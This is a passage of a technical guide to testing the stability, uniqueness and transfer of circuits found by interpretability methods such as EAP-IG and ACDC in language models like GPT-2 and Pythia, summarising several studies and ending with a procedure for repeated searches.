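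7. Repeat the test on new prompts. Rewording that leaves the answer unchanged should leave the score unchanged. For indirect object identification, CircuitKIT also tries prompts that spread the context over two sentences, and divides the new score by the original one. That ratio is meaningful only if the original score is clearly above zero.
8. If the circuit is meant to guide a change to the model, make the change and measure the result. Seth and colleagues compared ten ways of choosing which parts of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to delete. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the choices with higher patching scores tended to preserve less of the model's accuracy (a rank correlation of −0.78). This is one model and one task, but it is reason enough not to use a faithfulness score as a forecast.

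## Testing whether the result is stable and unique

A circuit with a high faithfulness score may be only one of many that a search could have returned. A researcher who claims that the model uses a particular circuit to perform a task has to check whether a second search finds the same edges, and whether a very different set of edges would score just as well.

The usual measure of overlap between two circuits is the Jaccard index, the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Two circuits of 20 edges each that share 16 have a Jaccard index of 16 / 24 ≈ 0.67.

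### Many explanations of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Maniu and colleagues, 2025) examines uniqueness in MLPs small enough for a computer to check every candidate explanation. The MLPs compute Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. As Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the work, it tried both finding a circuit and then interpreting it, and starting with an algorithm and then looking for it in the network. Neither strategy gave a unique answer. One network could contain several circuits that made no errors, one circuit could have several valid interpretations, and several algorithms could pass the same causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

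Two interpretations of the same neuron can both be valid. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 when both of its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. It computes AND if 1 stands for "true", but OR if 0 stands for "true", because it outputs 0 whenever at least one input is 0. Both descriptions correctly predict the result of every intervention on the neuron.

That ambiguity affects only the labels. Having several error-free circuits is more serious, because they imply different conclusions about which parts of the network matter.

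### How much circuits change between runs

Nobody can check every subgraph of a language model, so researchers change one part of the procedure, repeat the search and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard did this for EAP-IG and related gradient methods in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026).

They first measured how much an edge's effect varies between prompts, by patching every edge in GPT-2 small on every prompt for indirect object identification. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean, while for EAP's estimates it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of a tenth of the mean. That is precise enough to find the strongest edges, but near the cut-off, where many edges have similar effects, small errors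 can still change which ones enter the circuit.

They then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three standard tasks. In the table, circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 0.440 |
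| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

The errors in the last row look low partly because Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the prompts for subject–verb agreement, the task with the highest errors in the Llama models. Oddly, resampling old prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did. The two sets of prompts probably differed in some way besides variety. Resampling reduces variety by leaving some prompts out and repeating others, but this can hardly explain why the error for indirect object identification in Llama-3.2-1B was 0.66 with resampled prompts and 0.15 with new ones.

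The choice of settings affected the circuits even more than the choice of data. For Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama, one version of EAP-IG summed the scores and used average activations, while another took the median and used matched prompts. Their circuits, of 28 and 10 edges, shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. The strength of the corruption also changed the result in GPT-2 small. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted prompts with random noise, the overlap between circuits varied most at a noise amplitude of about 0.2.

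The two Greater-Than circuits had nearly the same error (0.19 and 0.20), but results for indirect object identification in the same model make it doubtful that they are equally good explanations. There, five settings gave circuits of 3 to 12 edges, all with an error of 0.69. Such a high error, unchanged across different sets of edges, suggests that the circuits were too small to restore the behaviour. If two circuits both fail to restore a behaviour, the differences between them do not show that it has two explanations.

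GPT-2 small is a better test. With resampled prompts, its circuits for indirect object identification had an average overlap of 0.67 and an error of 0.11, but again circuits of 5 and 20 edges had almost the same error. For subject–verb agreement, every run returned the same circuit, which probably consisted of a single edge. The study is therefore good evidence that these searches return unstable sets of edges, but weaker evidence that many different circuits explain a behaviour equally well.

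Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- resample the prompts and report the average overlap between circuits, together with the standard deviation of the circuit error divided by its mean;
- report how the circuit depends on the settings, and disclose when a mechanism appears only under some of them;
- vary the corruption, including its strength, instead of relying on one version.

The overlap between runs could be low even if the important edges stay the same and only the less important ones change.

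### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. In their task, the prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The correct next word is the target. The rule is the same for all words, so they could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

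They drew words from four frequency bands, with the same mix of word lengths in each. A fifth condition, the control, sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three separate samples per condition in each of five models, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits. The last column of the table shows how much of a circuit's accuracy remains if it keeps only the edges found in all five conditions.

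| Model | Overlap, same condition | Overlap, different conditions | Accuracy, own condition | Accuracy, other conditions | Accuracy kept by strict core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 71% |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 67% |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 14% |

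Circuits from the same condition overlapped slightly more than circuits from different conditions, and the difference was statistically clear in every model. In all but the smallest model, rare words also gave larger circuits. The circuits worked almost as well on the other conditions as on their own, even though a researcher looking only at their structure might conclude that the models copy rare and common words by partly different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this mismatch phantom specialization.

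The strict core performs badly in large models, but a looser core, made of the edges found in at least three of the five conditions, performs almost as well as the full circuit. In the four models above 70 million parameters, the looser core closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict core and the full circuit. Redundancy can explain the difference. If two edges are interchangeable and each search keeps one of them, then one of the two must appear in at least three of the five searches, so the looser core always includes it. The strict core includes it only if all five searches keep the same edge.

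The edges also varied between repeated searches within one condition. In the 1.4B model, only 21% to 27% of them appeared in all three runs. Even so, each model's circuits were about as accurate on another run's test prompts as on their own, with average ratios between 0.990 and 1.017.

The paper also reports that adding one condition's specific edges to the strict core helped other conditions 81% to 97% as much as it helped that condition. It defines condition-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains equal the whole gap between the strict core and the full circuit. The researchers therefore seem to have added every edge outside the core, which makes this largely the same transfer test.

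One result fits less well with a shared mechanism. In the 1.4B model, circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% accuracy on the two more common bands, but circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Comparing circuits of equal size would show whether size explains all of it.

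They also replaced the model's activations at the last token with those from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output then followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, where the activation may already contain the answer. The result therefore shows that the models represent the answer in the same way for rare and common words, but it is weaker evidence of how they find it.

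Another 75 circuits, for subject–verb agreement, also differed in structure but worked across word-frequency bands. Their average advantage on their own band was 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger on this task.

The choice of search method made a large difference. At the same circuit size as ACDC, EAP-IG's circuits for the copying task reached only 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models. They needed two to five times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy. These larger circuits also transferred well, and their advantage on their own condition was at most 4.6 percentage points.

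### Positive control and statistical power

Failing to find a difference means little unless the same tests would have detected a real one. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. After one cue, the model had to copy a word from the prompt. After the other, it had to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table.

Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads in the later layers damaged only the copying, while ablating the MLP blocks there damaged only the memorised answers. The researchers therefore knew, before they searched for any circuits, that these six models used different components for the two rules.

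The same procedure detected the difference in all six. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, not far above the 0.141 expected from their sizes. A circuit's accuracy fell from 0.999 on its own rule to 0.577 on the other, and the edges specific to one rule didn't help on the other. The tests can therefore detect mechanisms that are almost completely separate, but the control doesn't show that they would detect a subtler difference in an ordinary language model.

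The transfer test also has limited statistical power. In the copying task, it had an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, and could easily miss smaller ones. It detected an advantage in all five models, ranging from 1.6 to 2.9 points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that this small advantage came from using another prompt's activations as replacement values, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros the larger models could hardly do the task, so there was little to compare. With average activations, the advantage was not statistically significant, but in the three largest models it was 5 to 7 points, more than in the original test. The data rule out large differences between the mechanisms for rare and common words, but not small ones.

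### Edge-level and source-level evaluation

These accuracies come from edge-level evaluation, which keeps only the edges in the circuit and ablates all others. Many studies use a more lenient test, source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if at least one of them is in the circuit.

Suppose a circuit includes the edge from head A to head B but not the edges from A to C and D. Edge-level evaluation ablates the edges to C and D, while source-level evaluation leaves them intact. Under source-level evaluation, including one edge from an early component can therefore keep hundreds of others intact.

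Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the strict core's accuracy at both edge level and source level. In the 1.4B model, it rose from about 12% at edge level to about 97% at source level, and in the 70M model it rose by 22 percentage points. The increase is large because the strict core lacks many edges that the task needs, and source-level evaluation restores them. In contrast, the 1.4B model's full circuits were already right 88% of the time, so their accuracy could rise by at most 12 points.

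Source-level evaluation can show whether a set of heads and MLP blocks is enough for the task, but it can't test a claim about specific connections.

### Circuits from mixed datasets

A circuit can also perform well because it combines several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks and searching for a single circuit. One pair was indirect object identification and sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. The table shows faithfulness scores for EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small, each with 5% of the model's edges.

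| Prompts used in the search | Score on indirect object identification | Score on sequence completion |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Sequence completion | −0.47 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.63 | 0.63 |

Each single-task circuit did poorly on the other task, but the mixed circuit did as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 27% were in both single-task circuits, 39% only in the first, 32% only in the second and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore combines parts of both single-task circuits, and the search did not find a new mechanism for the two tasks.

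All three circuits are the same size, so the mixed one contains only about two thirds of the edges in the circuit for indirect object identification. The mixed circuit scores the same on that task, which suggests that many of the missing edges contributed little.

A score of 0.63 on indirect object identification therefore doesn't show that a circuit is specific to that task, because the mixed circuit has the same score and also completes sequences. To support that claim, a researcher has to show that the circuit does badly on other tasks. A high score also doesn't show that the model handles all the prompts in a dataset in the same way, because EAP-IG averages its scores over the prompts and always returns one circuit, even if the model uses different mechanisms for different prompts.

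The pattern appeared in all ten combinations of model and task pair that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, and in seven of nine with EAP. One exception was a mixture of arithmetic and entity binding (recalling which object is in which box) in Llama-3.1-8B. The mixed circuit scored 0.71 on arithmetic but 0.08 on entity binding, so a search can also produce a circuit that works for one task and largely fails on the other.

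Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within a task. They varied the word order, the number of items or the kind of label, and tested each circuit on other variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss exceeded the variation expected from sampling the test prompts. Of 136 pairs of variants, circuits transferred in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86 and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first of eight objects scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth.

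The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. A failure in one direction may just mean that the harder variant needs extra steps. Even a failure in both directions isn't conclusive, because each circuit could include at most 5% of edges and may have left out parts that the other variant needs.

Overlap between circuits was a poor predictor of transfer. Its median was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for those that transferred in one and 0.45 for those that transferred in neither. Pythia-1.4B's circuits overlapped even less between conditions, yet most of them transferred well. The two studies are compatible because changing how common the words are doesn't change the copying rule, while asking about a different position in a list may require a different way of finding the answer.

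Rai and colleagues propose grouping the prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores every edge on each prompt, clusters prompts with similar scores and finds one circuit per cluster. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2 small, each of the seven clusters contained prompts from only one task. Within a single task, the method was useful mainly for the seven pairs that failed to transfer in both directions. In four of those pairs, the resulting circuits clearly divided the variants between them, compared with two for random groupings. For the other pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the clusters are best treated as hypotheses to test.

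### Comparing a circuit with random ones

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for the copying task with 100 random circuits that had the same number of edges, and the discovered circuit always did better. If a circuit were no better than a random one, it would have a 1/101 chance, or about 1%, of ranking first among the 101.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) presents formal tests for circuits. Some check whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour better than random circuits do, and whether removing it does more damage than removing random edges. Stricter tests check whether the circuit matches the full model, whether the rest of the network carries no information about the task, and whether every edge in the circuit is needed.

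The tests covered six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model, met the ideal criteria. The circuits found in trained transformers, including the one for indirect object identification, met them only to varying degrees. Beating random circuits is thus a much weaker result than passing the strict tests.

Random circuits can also be too easy to beat. Edges drawn at random from a large graph often don't connect the input to the output, so almost any circuit that does will outperform them. A harder comparison replaces some of the circuit's edges with others that keep it connected. Méloux and colleagues point out that the 2024 tests take the circuit as given. A circuit can pass them even if a search on new prompts would have returned different edges.

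### When different circuits share one mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that different circuits needn't imply different mechanisms. Small differences in the prompts can change which of several interchangeable edges ACDC keeps. The circuits then differ in their less important edges but contain the same main steps.

Two findings support this for the copying task. In a ranking of all edges by EAP-IG score, most edges found in only one condition fell below the cut-off for a circuit of that size, while those in the strict core usually ranked well above it. The strict core also contained most of the heads in a well-known copying mechanism. In this mechanism, some heads attend to the previous token, and others, called induction heads, use that information to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

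The model might instead contain several complete routes, each able to do the task alone. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their results are consistent with this but do not establish it. Their ablations are evidence against fully separate routes, because removing any one of the 75 circuits lowered accuracy to at most 0.44%, so no complete route remained outside it. The routes could still partly overlap, and removing several circuits in different combinations would help identify them.

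It can also be a mistake to assume that two circuits with identical components process their inputs in the same way. Franco and colleagues (2026), whose work Bayat Makou and colleagues discuss, found that the same Name Mover Head can carry different internal signals on different sentence templates.

### A procedure for repeated searches

1. Repeat the search on at least three independent samples of prompts, or five for models with a billion parameters or more. If new prompts are hard to write, resample the existing ones. ACDC averaged about ten GPU-hours per circuit in the Pythia study, so large numbers of repeats are practical only with gradient methods. Report the average overlap and the spread of the scores.
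2. Keep the samples fixed and change one setting at a time, including the replacement value and the way the method combines scores over prompts. First check that each circuit clearly outperforms the fully ablated model, since differences between circuits that don't work are uninformative.
3. Keep the edges that recur in most runs, such as two out of three, and test the resulting circuit at edge level on new prompts. Requiring an edge to appear in every run can remove interchangeable edges that the circuit needs.
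4. Divide the prompts by features that might matter, such as word order, length or word frequency, and find a circuit for each group. Test every circuit on every group and on at least one unrelated task. A loss counts as a failure to transfer only if it exceeds the variation between samples of test prompts.
5. Use at least 100 random circuits of the same size as a baseline, and add altered versions of the circuit that remain connected. Compare the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing random edges.
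6. If the circuits transfer well, report the smallest difference that the test could have detected, and run the same procedure on a model known to use two mechanisms. If they don't, repeat the transfer test with larger circuits before concluding that the model uses more than one mechanism.
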